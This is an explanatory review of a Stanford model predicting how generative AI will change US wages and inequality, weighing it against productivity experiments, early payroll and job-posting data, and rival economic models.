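Engineering ranks second among fields of study, even though architecture and engineering is one of the occupational groups where average wages are predicted to fall most. These results are compatible because the ranking is based on the value of a graduate's skills wherever they might use them, including in construction or repair, and doesn't account for how many people move into engineering jobs. It also assumes that students' choices stay the same. If many more of them chose engineering, its advantage would shrink.

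Lower returns to verbal and social skill could also affect racial inequality. Althoff and Reichardt cite research by Erik Hurst and colleagues, who argue that the Black–white wage gap stopped narrowing after 1980 because of discrimination combined with rising returns to abstract work. If AI lowers those returns, the gap might start to narrow again. Althoff and Reichardt did not calculate this effect, and their model does not include race.

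### If AI could also do physical work

Cleaners and construction workers do well in these predictions partly because generative AI can't do physical work. In the November draft, Althoff and Reichardt also considered generative AI combined with smart robots and self-driving vehicles. They asked the language models to rate what the robots and vehicles could do in each task.

Average wages then rise by 39 percent instead of 24, and inequality falls in a similar way. The effects on occupations are larger, and several reverse. Production and transportation workers gain from generative AI alone, but with robots and self-driving vehicles their wage bills fall by more than a quarter. Food preparation and farming also go from large gains to large losses. These jobs rely on manual skills that robots would have and require little of the other skills that might protect them.

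The main winners are education occupations and community and social service occupations, whose wage bills more than double. With generative AI alone, an occupation's education level has little relation to how well it does. Once AI has physical abilities, occupations with more educated workers do much better, and math skills become even more valuable. The winning occupations are also far less likely to employ Black workers, so this kind of AI could hinder any narrowing of the racial wage gap.

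Althoff and Reichardt caution that these estimates are more uncertain than those for generative AI. One reason for caution is that the prompt for rating robots included sample answers in which robots can fully automate attaching parts on an assembly line and moving goods around a warehouse. These may well have pushed up the ratings for production and transportation. The 27 percent saving on automated tasks also comes from experiments with generative AI. Savings from robots could be quite different, because robots have to be built, powered and repaired.

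The June version no longer discusses this scenario. Its moderate scenario includes dishwashing robots and self-driving taxis, but the ratings are about generative AI, so the occupational predictions mostly leave out the competition these machines would create for kitchen workers and drivers.

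## Do less skilled workers really gain more from AI?

When people of different ability do the same task with AI, the less able usually gain more. Althoff and Reichardt cite four studies that found this as their reason for adding simplification to the model. The studies are good evidence that AI can narrow gaps in performance, but none of them measured the effect on pay.

### The experiments behind simplification

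In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant was trained on the conversations of successful agents. Agents with access resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents gained 30 percent or more, while the most experienced agents became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly.

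*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a review of such studies, reports that even the same agent gained more on rare problems, where they had less practice, than on common ones. This fits simplification well. Similarly, the review reports that AI that writes up doctors' notes saves the most time for those who were slow at it.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the two other early experiments. In one, Noy and Zhang gave writing tasks to 444 college-educated professionals in an online trial. Access to ChatGPT raised the quality of their work by 0.45 standard deviations (a measure of how much people typically differ) and cut the time they took by 0.83 standard deviations. Those who were weaker writers at the start gained more.

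Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited the AI, consultants who used it worked 25 percent faster. Compared with their own earlier scores, the quality of their work rose by 43 percent in the weaker half and 17 percent in the stronger half. Some of the weaker half probably did unusually badly on the first task and would have improved anyway, so the true gap between the halves' gains may be smaller.

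All three studies used AI from 2023 or earlier. They show that the pattern existed then, not how much today's AI helps anyone.

In the fourth study, run between September and November 2025, Cruces and colleagues gave 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45 an email from an imaginary boss. The participants had to work out from several documents what was going wrong in a business, then write a reply proposing a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The less educated participants had finished high school but completed less than half of any further degree. The scores below are in standard deviations from the average score of less educated participants without AI.

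| | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less educated | 0 | 1.24 |
| More educated | 0.55 | 1.38 |
| Gap | 0.55 | 0.14 |

AI closed about 75 percent of the gap between the more and less educated. The less educated gained 1.24 and the more educated gained 0.83, so both groups shared about two-thirds of the larger gain. In the model's terms, the shared part resembles augmentation, and only the remaining 0.41 resembles simplification.

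The table also shows that the gap depends heavily on who uses AI. If only the more educated had used it, the gap would have grown from 0.55 to 1.38. In the United States, graduates are much more likely than others to use AI at work.

Some of the extra gain may come from automation rather than simplification, and in the model automation does little to narrow wage gaps. Participants who relied heavily on the assistant did well even when they put in little effort. If AI does nearly all the work, everyone hands in something similar, but an employer has less reason to pay for the person. A score for the finished email can't distinguish between AI making the task simpler and AI doing it for the participant.

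The size of the model's effect is at least plausible. On a task that requires level 4 in all five skills, the average cut in requirements in the June version's moderate scenario would make a worker at level 2.9 in each skill about 30 percent more productive, and a worker at level 3.3 about 11 percent more productive. The weaker worker's productivity relative to the stronger one's would rise by about 17 percent (1.30 / 1.11 = 1.17), compared with 22 percent among the consultants (1.43 / 1.17 = 1.22). But experimenters tend to choose tasks that AI is good at, while the model applies its ratings to nearly every task in the economy.

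### When better workers gain more

In some experiments, more skilled people gained more from AI. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written course materials, offers a convincing explanation. AI narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger users when it supplied expertise the weaker ones lacked or when its output was reliably good, but it widened the gap or did harm when users had to judge for themselves which of its answers to trust.

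Otis and colleagues gave entrepreneurs in Kenya an AI assistant for business advice. It had no significant effect on their revenue or profit on average. According to Cruces and colleagues, it helped owners whose businesses had been doing well and hurt those whose businesses had been doing badly. Business advice is open-ended, and picking the good suggestions takes the same judgment as running the business well.

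In *When GenAI increases inequality*, Roldán (2024) gave AI support to randomly chosen students preparing for one-on-one debates in a university competition. The more able students gained significantly more. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also set their consultants a task beyond the AI's abilities, and those who used AI were less likely to get it right.

The model uses language models' ratings of AI's abilities. Althoff and Reichardt report that these ratings place judgment and decision making among the four skills that AI simplifies most. In the experiments, however, AI helped weaker users least when they had to judge its advice. The ratings may therefore overstate how much AI simplifies managerial and professional work, where much of the pay is for judgment. But the experiments used older AI, and users need less judgment when the advice is more reliable.

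People may also differ in how well they can get useful answers from AI and check them, a skill that the model leaves out. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, had people teach themselves a technical subject, some with a language model and some with traditional resources. Gains from AI depended on this skill, and neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted them. People who used AI badly gained little or even lost. In the Argentine trial, the more educated participants wrote more detailed prompts, which is one reason AI did not close the gap completely.

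AI can also narrow the gap between workers by making the best ones perform worse. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment with after-sales agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba around the winter of 2023–24. An AI assistant drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. The weakest agents gained the most. Among the top fifth of agents, customer ratings fell and more customers came back with the same problem.

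The top agents used the assistant less than their colleagues did, so they probably weren't relying on it too much. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted the way these agents handled several chats at once, an effect the model doesn't include. A firm can stop giving a tool to people it doesn't help, so this part of the narrowing might not last.

### Programmers and newer AI

Studies of programmers disagree about who gains more from AI. In three field experiments with 4,867 developers, Cui and colleagues found that a coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26 percent, and that less experienced developers gained more. Daniotti and colleagues examined data on more than 160,000 developers and found gains mainly among experienced ones. Cruces and colleagues cite both studies. The field experiments are better evidence of cause and effect because access to the assistant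 was random.

A trial at Google provides almost no evidence about whether less skilled workers gain more from AI. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) asked 96 of the company's engineers to complete the same task in the summer of 2024. Those with AI took 96 minutes on average, and those without took 114. Senior engineers appeared to gain more, but the p-value for this difference was 0.706, which means a difference at least this large would turn up about 70 percent of the time even if seniority had no effect on the gain from AI.

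The best-known negative result comes from METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems. In early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. METR did not test beginners, so this result can't show that less skilled people gain less. If anything, it fits the idea that experts have the least to gain.

METR began a second trial in August 2025. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18 percent less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4 percent less, though neither estimate was clearly different from zero. The true gains were probably larger, because some developers refused to take part to avoid working without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable, and it did not compare the developers by skill.

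Reviews of the research give only modest support to the idea that beginners gain more. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found that junior developers appear to benefit more, while results for senior developers are mixed. They also found that studies based on developers' opinions are more favorable to AI than those based on objective measurements.

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 productivity studies published between 2022 and 2025. Developers' experience made no significant difference to the gains, but with so few studies a real difference could easily go unnoticed. The setting mattered more, with average gains of 0.73 standard deviations in the laboratory, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. Only the laboratory figure was clearly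 above zero. The time savings in the Stanford paper's model are close to the average of the experiments, so this is also a reason to doubt the size of the average wage gain.

Newer tools do more of the work themselves. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, and others used a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples. With the chatbot, students who knew more about web programming produced more accurate code. With the agent, prior knowledge made no measurable difference to accuracy.

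The agent evened out users' results but not their understanding of the code. Its users scored much lower on questions about their own code, and those who had known more at the start still understood more. An employer who only needs working code might pay them all equally, but one who needs somebody to notice the agent's mistakes would pay more to those who understand the code.

This agent also ran on GPT-4.1, which is far less capable than the agents of late 2026. None of these trials compares skilled and less skilled people using the newest agents. As agents do more of a task, people's results should become more alike, but this would be closer to automation than to simplification.

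### Does AI stop people learning?

In the model, workers learn less from easier tasks. The experiment by Shen and Tamkin is consistent with this. Developers who used AI scored lower on a quiz about their work, and the largest difference was on questions about debugging. The developers without AI ran into more errors, and Anthropic suggests that they learned to debug by fixing them. This resembles the model's rule that people learn from work slightly beyond their ability.

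The same experiment is much weaker evidence on how people should use AI. Participants chose their own way of using AI, and each of the six patterns describes only two to seven people. Those who asked for explanations may already have been more eager to learn.

Other experiments found that AI can help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, with or without AI. They then tested everyone without AI, immediately and again a week later. The students who had used AI learned more. They also spent less time drafting and more time reading and searching for information, and found learning more enjoyable.

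Some evidence also comes from the workplace, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues found signs that the assistant helped support agents learn. According to *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), these agents remained faster during outages, when they had to work without the assistant.

In Argentina, Cruces and colleagues followed the main task with questions that everyone answered without AI. Among less educated participants, those who had used the AI assistant in the main task scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who had not, but 0.20 lower than more educated participants who had used it. Heavy users did much better on these questions only if they had also put effort into the task.

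Maier and colleagues found no significant effect of AI on learning across ten studies of programming courses, but the results varied widely. AI seems to harm learning when it replaces effort and to help when it frees time for harder thinking. The Stanford paper's model does not include this distinction.

If AI did not reduce learning at all, simplification should no longer lower average wages. The gain in the moderate scenario, before adoption costs, would then be at least 32 percent, the combined effect of augmentation and automation, instead of 28 percent. The evidence can't settle whether AI reduces learning over a career, because the experiments measured learning over hours or months, while workers in the model fall behind over whole careers.

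### From performance to pay

Even if AI makes people's work more equal, their pay may not become more equal. In *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, the economist Lichtinger accepts the results of the experiments but argues that they are weak evidence about inequality in the economy as a whole.

Each of these experiments compares people doing the same task, so they don't show how AI affects pay gaps between occupations. Suppose two analysts earn $40 and $60 an hour and a cleaner earns $15. AI raises the analysts' pay to $55 and $66 and does nothing for the cleaner. The pay gap between the analysts shrinks from 50 percent to 20 percent, but their average pay rises from 3.3 times the cleaner's to 4 times. GovAI's *AI's Impact on Income Inequality in the US* similarly warns that AI may mainly help people who already earn more.

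Lichtinger points out that tasks also differ by seniority. A new lawyer drafts memos, while a partner looks after clients and decides on strategy. If a trial gave them both the same memo to write, the new lawyer would probably gain more from AI. But AI is better at memos than at looking after clients, so the firm may need fewer new lawyers.

A trial would not show this, because it gives AI to people who already have the work and keeps them in it. It doesn't measure whether firms cut jobs or decide not to fill them. AI may also let people into occupations they weren't qualified for, which could reduce inequality, but a trial would miss this too. Lichtinger thinks the overall effect on inequality is still an open question.

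Althoff and Reichardt built their model to bridge this gap, and they call it a "laboratory" for working out how changes in tasks would affect the whole economy. In the example above, the price of analysis would fall as analysts produced more, which would hold back their pay. If some cleaners became analysts, the remaining cleaners would earn more.

The model does produce the widening that Lichtinger describes, but it is small, and simplification more than reverses it. If simplification is real and roughly as large as the ratings imply, the model is a reasonable answer to his point about occupations.

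It is a much weaker answer to his point about seniority. In the model, everyone in an occupation has the same list of tasks, and less skilled workers spend more of their time on the hard ones. Law firms instead give more of the hard tasks to senior lawyers. If AI took over drafting, new lawyers in the model would spend all their time on the remaining work, including clients and strategy. In a real firm, the partners might keep that work and hire fewer new lawyers, so the model may be too optimistic about people starting out in such professions.

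The experiments also don't test the model's most important step. For pay to become more equal between occupations, AI has to make outsiders good enough at a job to be hired. The Argentine trial comes closest, because people with little higher education did office work almost as well as graduates, but the task took about 20 minutes and needed no specialist knowledge.

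## Have jobs and wages begun to move as predicted?

Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment has shifted slightly between occupations in the directions the model predicts, but relative wages have hardly moved. The predicted fall in inequality is a change in relative wages, so it has not yet been confirmed or contradicted. Althoff and Reichardt ran two tests, one in the November 2025 draft and one in the June 2026 version. Other economists have studied the same years with much larger payroll records.

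### Predicted and actual wage bills

In the November draft, Althoff and Reichardt compared the model's predictions with what happened to each occupation in the Current Population Survey (CPS), the US government's monthly survey of households. They used data on people aged 18 to 65 from 2020 to 2025 and combined the months into half-years to reduce noise. Their main outcome was each occupation's share of the economy's total wage bill. In simplified form, they estimated

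*Y*ₒₜ = *β*ₜ · *P*ₒ + *α*ₒ + *γ*ₜ + controls

where *Y*ₒₜ is the actual share of occupation *o* in half-year *t*, and *P*ₒ is the change in that share that the model expects AI to cause in the long run. The term *α*ₒ captures lasting differences between occupations, and *γ*ₜ captures anything that affects all occupations equally in a given half-year. The controls allow for separate trends in occupations with different education levels, demographics and pre-AI wages.

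The coefficient *β*ₜ measures how much of the predicted change has appeared since just before ChatGPT's release, where 0 means none and 1 means all. By mid-2025 it had reached about 0.08. For example, if the model predicts that an occupation's share of all wages will grow from 4 to 5 percent, its share would have been about 4.08 percent by then. An effect this small is consistent with the model, which predicts long-run changes.

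Employment began to move in the predicted direction about a year after ChatGPT's release, but the paper found no meaningful effect on wages. The wage estimates seem much less precise. The wage chart runs from −1 to 1, while the employment chart runs from −0.1 to 0.05, so a wage effect of 8 percent could easily have gone unnoticed.

Some of the employment changes started before 2022, which is one reason Althoff and Reichardt call the evidence only suggestive. Their proposed explanation is that some occupations, such as radiologists and telemarketers, were already using AI tools. The pandemic seems at least as likely an explanation. Cooks rank 12th of 93 occupations in the November predictions, and restaurants cut staff in 2020 and then hired again. That rehiring would look like an early effect of AI in this test.

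Even a perfect result would not show whether AI had changed average wages. If AI had raised everyone's pay by 10 percent, each occupation's share of total pay would be unchanged, and so would *β*ₜ.

The test also provides little evidence about inequality. It ignores pay gaps within occupations, and an occupation's share can grow because more people work there, even if they earn no more. The predicted wage bills also depend mostly on automation, while the model's fall in inequality comes from simplification. The predictions could therefore be largely right even if AI made no task easier.

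The June version leaves this test out of its main text. The 8 percent applies to the November predictions, not the newer ones.

### What employers ask for

In June, Althoff and Reichardt used job postings to check whether AI is simplifying work where their ratings suggest it should. They took a random sample of US postings from a Revelio Labs database that holds the full text of more than 5 billion postings since 2007. They measured each occupation's expertise by how often its postings used words specific to a professional field. They compared this measure with the simplification ratings from the slow scenario, to avoid including abilities that AI does not have yet.

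Before 2022, the expertise measure followed the same trend in occupations with high and low simplification ratings. It then fell faster in those with high ratings, and the decline accelerated. By early 2026, an occupation rated one standard deviation above average had lost 0.4 standard deviations of expertise relative to one with an average rating. The word "skill" and technical terms such as "Python" and "Excel" also became rarer in job postings for highly rated occupations.

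This is a better test of simplification than the one based on wage bills, and the lack of an earlier trend is encouraging. But a posting describes the worker an employer asks for, which is not quite the same as the skill the job requires. Employers may also have changed how they write postings. Research cited in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) suggests that AI leads employers to post more jobs, with less intention of filling them.

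The mix of jobs on offer also affects what postings mention. Suppose software companies stopped looking for specialists after 2022, while hospitals and banks kept advertising for ordinary programmers. The average posting for a programmer would then mention less expertise, even if programming had not become any easier. A slump in technology hiring would also make technical terms rarer in postings.

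The size of the effect is also hard to interpret, because a fall of 0.4 standard deviations in expert vocabulary does not translate into levels on the model's 1-to-7 skill scale. The fall supports the ratings' ranking of occupations, but not their estimate that AI would cut skill requirements by about a quarter in the moderate scenario.

Lower skill requirements are an assumption of the model, while higher wages and lower inequality are its results. Job postings can support the assumption, but they don't test the results because they don't show who gets the job or whether that person could have got it before. If AI is making demanding occupations easier to enter, beginners should be among the first to benefit, but payroll data suggest that many are finding it harder to get in.

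### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records through June 2026 from the payroll company ADP, which cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They divided occupations into five groups by AI exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could help with or take over. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment grew by about 4 percent in the most exposed group and by 6 percent overall. They found no sign of widespread job losses from AI.

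Among workers aged 22 to 25, by contrast, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

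Most of the change comes from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. This fits the model fairly well. In the model, workers can choose any first occupation without penalty but face one if they switch later, so when an occupation becomes less attractive, new workers should start avoiding it before many existing workers leave.

But in the model, beginners avoid an occupation because it offers worse pay or prospects. In the ADP data, starting pay for young people shows no obvious relationship with AI exposure. Firms seem to be offering fewer jobs at about the same pay. The model doesn't allow for applicants who want a job at the going wage and can't get one.

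The losses are also concentrated where automation seems most likely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on conversations with its chatbot Claude to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those in which they mostly work with it. In occupations where handing tasks over was one standard deviation more common, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew about 10 percent less. Working with AI had no clear link to employment growth in this age group, but was associated with slightly faster growth among workers over 40.

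The pattern suggests that AI replaces some of what beginners do and helps experienced workers, rather than making jobs easier to enter, which should have benefited young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest this may be because AI is good at knowledge that people can write down and teach in a classroom, which is most of what new graduates have to offer, and worse at what people learn through practice. They found some support for this in differences between occupations, but the result for young workers is no longer statistically significant after controlling for education.

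The model could still be right that simplification helps lower-skill workers, even if it is harder for young people to start a career, because age is not the same as skill. A 24-year-old graduate may score higher than a 50-year-old clerk on all five of the model's skills.

### Is it AI or interest rates?

US interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Higher rates make firms more cautious about hiring, and young people depend on hiring more than people who already have jobs do. A review of the evidence by the research institute Brookings describes a study by Iscenko and Millet, who found that job postings fell more in AI-exposed occupations but that the decline began before ChatGPT's release. They argue that rising interest rates explain the timing better than AI does. According to the same review, Frank and colleagues found similar results.

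Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation using an estimate of how strongly each occupation responds to interest rates. Occupations that respond strongly, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure, but the explanation would hold only if they tended to have high exposure. The table shows how employment of 22-to-25-year-olds changed in the most exposed group of occupations relative to the least exposed, after controlling for different occupational characteristics.

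| Control | Relative change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| None | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points |

Controlling for interest rates makes no difference. This is not conclusive, because the estimates of sensitivity to rates come from before 2020 and mostly reflect goods-producing industries, while AI affects office work more. But the gap also kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall. Interest rates may have contributed to the decline in 2022, but they are a poor explanation for what has happened since.

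The pandemic does not fully explain the decline either. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell back to where it started by November 2022. The end of a pandemic boom could explain the fall up to that point, but relative employment kept falling, to about 17 points below its 2018–19 level.

Education is a more serious problem. Controlling for the share of workers with a degree halves the estimate, and with all three controls it is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt graduates' job prospects. Or AI may replace what people learn at college, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's own effect. The data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. But even in occupations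 with few graduates, young workers' employment fell in the most exposed jobs and rose in the least exposed ones, so education is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

It is also unclear how well the ADP figures represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations grew by 13 points in the ADP data but by only about 2 points in a large government survey, the American Community Survey. The survey estimate is uncertain, ranging from a narrowing of 1.1 points to a widening of 5.5, but even the largest widening is less than half the ADP figure. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) trace the difference mainly to education, health care and public administration. They also acknowledge that estimates accounting for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to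 the choice of method.

Other studies disagree about young workers. Chandar (2025), in *AI and Labor Markets*, cites Humlum and Vestergaard, who found no difference in entry-level hiring between Danish firms that had adopted AI and those that hadn't. He also cites studies of US and British data that did find a decline.

*Navigating the research on AI's impact on work* (Chanoi, 2026), a review for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, describes a similar conflict. Babina and colleagues found that firms investing in AI hired more junior workers, while two later studies found that the share of junior jobs shrank. The likely reason is that Babina and colleagues' data end in 2018, before ChatGPT and similar tools existed. Their results are not much of a guide to the effects of generative AI.

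Brookings concludes that the evidence is inconclusive and that claims of harm to particular groups are premature. This is reasonable as a judgment about causes, but the review relies on the 2025 version of the ADP study, and the gap has grown since. AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, though perhaps by much less than 19 percent across the country.

The much larger upheaval the model predicts has shown little sign of starting so far. Brookings reports that the mix of occupations has changed about as fast over the past three years as it did after commercial computers arrived in 1984 and the commercial internet in 1996. Chanoi likewise found little evidence of large net job losses. If the model is right, most of the movement between occupations is still to come.

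### Have wages become more equal?

In the ADP records, base pay has followed similar trends in more and less exposed occupations and across age groups. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found small differences within particular groups. Inflation-adjusted pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs among people who stayed with the same employer, but starting pay for older new hires rose slightly faster in exposed jobs. The slower raises fit the research Hale described on AI holding back wage growth, but the faster rise in starting pay suggests the opposite.

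Base pay excludes bonuses, overtime, commissions and company shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations. If AI has reduced a consultant's bonus or increased a software engineer's shares, these data would not show it.

It may be too early for wages to have moved. Employers rarely cut pay, so they may respond to AI by hiring fewer people long before they lower wages. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest this explanation, and also that opposing effects on wages may have canceled out, since AI can take over both the most and the least expert parts of a job.

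In the model, automation mainly reduces an occupation's employment, while simplification raises its employment and lowers its average wage. So far, exposed jobs employ fewer young workers and pay has changed little, which looks more like automation. This counts somewhat against the predicted fall in inequality, which depends on simplification.

One study, by Chanoi, Azar, Gine and Sanz-Espín, found a pattern closer to the one the model predicts for simplification. Firms with more exposure to generative AI had fewer junior positions and more mid-level ones. In their explanation, less experienced people move up into mid-level jobs, and the larger supply of workers lowers the pay for those jobs. But the people moving up already worked at the firm, so the study doesn't show that outsiders with fewer skills are getting into those jobs.

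None of these studies measures the effect of AI on the 90–10 ratio. Chandar lists AI's effect on incomes and wealth among the questions that need more data. Even if the ratio has changed since 2022, AI's contribution would be very hard to identify. In the June version's slow scenario, the ratio eventually falls by 13 percent. If 8 percent of that fall had happened by mid-2025, as with the November draft's wage bills, the ratio would have dropped by about 1 percent, from 4.01 in the survey behind the model to 3.97. A shortage of restaurant and warehouse workers or a few state minimum wage increases could easily have a larger effect.

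This evidence therefore doesn't yet show whether AI has reduced or increased wage inequality. A more direct test would be to track whether people with low measured skills are entering occupations that used to be closed to them, and whether their pay is catching up with their colleagues' pay. Payroll records and job postings can't be used for this because they don't include a measure of workers' skills.

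## Do other economic models agree?

Other models of AI and wages disagree about inequality. Two predict a much smaller fall in inequality than the Stanford paper does, two predict a rise, and in three inequality can rise or fall. Most of them treat jobs as bundles of tasks and let workers change occupation, so readers can usually see which assumption causes a disagreement.

### More productive or less scarce

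Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026) challenge the Stanford paper most directly in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*. Like Althoff and Reichardt, they assume that AI lets people do work they weren't qualified for before. In their model, each worker has a single level of expertise and each occupation has an entry threshold. Workers above the threshold all do the job equally well, and those below can't do it at all.

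AI affects an occupation's wage in two opposing ways. It makes the people in the occupation more productive, which raises their pay. It also lowers the threshold, so more people qualify and the extra pay that came from scarcity shrinks. To a first approximation, the proportional change in the wage is

[ (*σ* − 1) · *g* − *n* ] / (*σ* + *ε*)

Here *g* is the share of working time that AI saves, and *n* is the number of newly qualified people who would take the job, as a share of those already in it. As in the Stanford model, *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between occupations, and *ε* measures how strongly the number of people in the occupation responds to its wage.

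Hosseini and Lichtinger used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to rate the expertise required by 19,265 tasks, with and without AI. With AI, the share of tasks that need high expertise, typically about a year of training, fell from 30 to 8 percent. In the average occupation, AI saves 17 percent of working time and makes an extra 11 percent of the whole workforce qualified for the job. The table shows their wage results as 90–10 ratios, which here cover only differences between occupations.

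| What AI changes | 90–10 ratio |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 3.17 |
| Entry thresholds only | 2.90 |
| Productivity only | 3.88 |
| Both | 3.46 |

With both effects, the ratio rises by 9 percent. The productivity effect is larger because AI saves the most time in well-paid occupations. Lower thresholds also have little effect on the best-paid jobs, because few people are close to qualifying for them.

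Hosseini and Lichtinger also run a calculation, separate from their overall result, in which AI makes retraining quicker but nobody becomes more productive. In this calculation, inequality (measured by the variance of log wages) falls by about 9 percent. The number of people in legal professions more than doubles and their wages fall by 17 percent, while wages in retail sales rise by about 5 percent. Half of the fall in inequality happens within five years and 80 percent within nine. This is useful evidence on how quickly easier entry into occupations could reduce inequality, but not on whether inequality would fall overall.

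Each effect has the same direction in both models, and without simplification, inequality would rise slightly in the Stanford model too. The models differ on which effect is larger. Hosseini and Lichtinger also count only part of the equalizing effect. Their model assumes that everyone in an occupation earns the same, so it leaves out any narrowing of pay gaps within occupations. If that narrowing were counted, total inequality would probably rise by less than 9 percent and could even fall.

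### Which tasks AI takes over

Hosseini and Lichtinger based their model on David Autor and Neil Thompson's *Expertise* (2025), which introduced the rule about automating expert and inexpert tasks. If AI takes over an occupation's expert tasks, less expert people can compete for the job and its pay falls. If it takes over the easier tasks, the remaining work is more specialized and fewer people can do it, so pay rises.

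For example, AI can automate a similar share of the tasks done by university teaching assistants and aerospace engineers. For teaching assistants, these tasks include grading and preparing course materials, which need relatively high expertise, so automating them raises the share of the workforce qualified for the job by close to 30 percentage points. For engineers, the tasks are mostly documentation and record keeping, and the qualified share barely changes.

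Under this rule, AI could raise or lower inequality, depending on which tasks it takes over in well-paid and badly paid occupations. According to Hosseini and Lichtinger, a study of job postings in 39 countries by Klein Teeselink and Carey found that advertised wages rose where automation increased the expertise a job required, as the rule predicts. Where automation reduced that expertise, wages did not rise, though the rule predicts that they would fall. Althoff and Reichardt include this mechanism as indirect simplification, but they estimate that it is small for AI.

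*Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2026) examines how AI affects individual workers within an occupation. In the model, each worker has a different mix of skills across many kinds of task. When AI takes over a task, workers spend more time on the others, so those who were unusually good at the automated task do worse and those who were bad at it do better.

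Suppose AI takes over a task that fills a fifth of two clerks' time. One of them was 50 percent more productive at it than at her other work. Her wage falls by about 8 percent, because she has lost the part of the job she did best. The other was a third less productive at it than at her other work, and her wage rises by about 8 percent. (This leaves out any change in pay that affects the whole occupation.)

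In their projections, people in moderately exposed occupations gain on average and people in highly exposed ones lose. This makes sense if people choose jobs that suit them. When AI takes over a small part of a job, that part is often something the worker wasn't best at, but a larger part is more likely to include the tasks they chose the job for.

In Freund and Mann's model, low earners gain slightly more than high earners. Their June 2026 slides plot wage changes by starting wage on a scale from −1 to +3 percent, so the difference between the two groups can't be more than about four points. Low earners gain more because analytical skills, which are more common among the well paid, lose value. The model includes automation but not simplification, so this is a separate reason to expect AI to reduce inequality.

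The two models differ on social skills. In the June version of the Stanford paper, all five skills lose value, including social skills. In Freund and Mann's model, social skills gain value because people whose paperwork AI takes over spend more time dealing with customers and colleagues. The results probably differ because in Althoff and Reichardt's model, AI also lowers the social skill that tasks require. This disagreement is a reason for caution in using the models to choose a career, since social skills are among the most widely recommended.

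The people who lose most also differ between versions of Freund and Mann's work. Their October 2025 draft holds the prices of what occupations produce fixed, and the workers who lose most are specialists in processing information who leave their jobs. In the 2026 version, prices adjust, and the largest losses are among people who stay in occupations highly exposed to AI. Moving would not help them much, because AI also reduces what they could earn in the other jobs that suit them.

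*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), a theoretical paper by Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs, compares AI that can only assist people with AI that can also work alone. It doesn't forecast wages. In its model, less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass on the problems they can't solve to more knowledgeable ones. If AI can only assist people, the least knowledgeable gain most, because they get help that used to come from experts. If AI can also work alone, the most knowledgeable gain most, because machines can do the routine work and leave them the hard problems. Total output is higher when AI can work alone.

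This matters for the Stanford result because most of the experiments behind simplification tested AI as an assistant. The Stanford model does include AI that works alone, but an automated task just drops out of the worker's job. Nobody in the model earns more by directing many AI agents. If such work becomes common and well paid, the model will have understated top earners' gains.

### When AI replaces people in some jobs and helps in others

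Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, reduce the question of which occupations gain to three numbers. Suppose AI makes one occupation's product cheaper relative to another's. Its relative wage then changes by the change in relative cost (in logs) multiplied by

(*a* − *σ*) / (*a* + *m* − 1)

Here *a* measures how easily AI can replace workers in the occupation, *σ* measures how strongly buyers respond to lower prices, and *m* measures how easily workers move between occupations. If *a* is larger than *σ*, AI mainly replaces people and the occupation's relative wage falls. If *σ* is larger, the extra sales from lower prices outweigh the replacement and the relative wage rises. *m* changes only the size of the effect.

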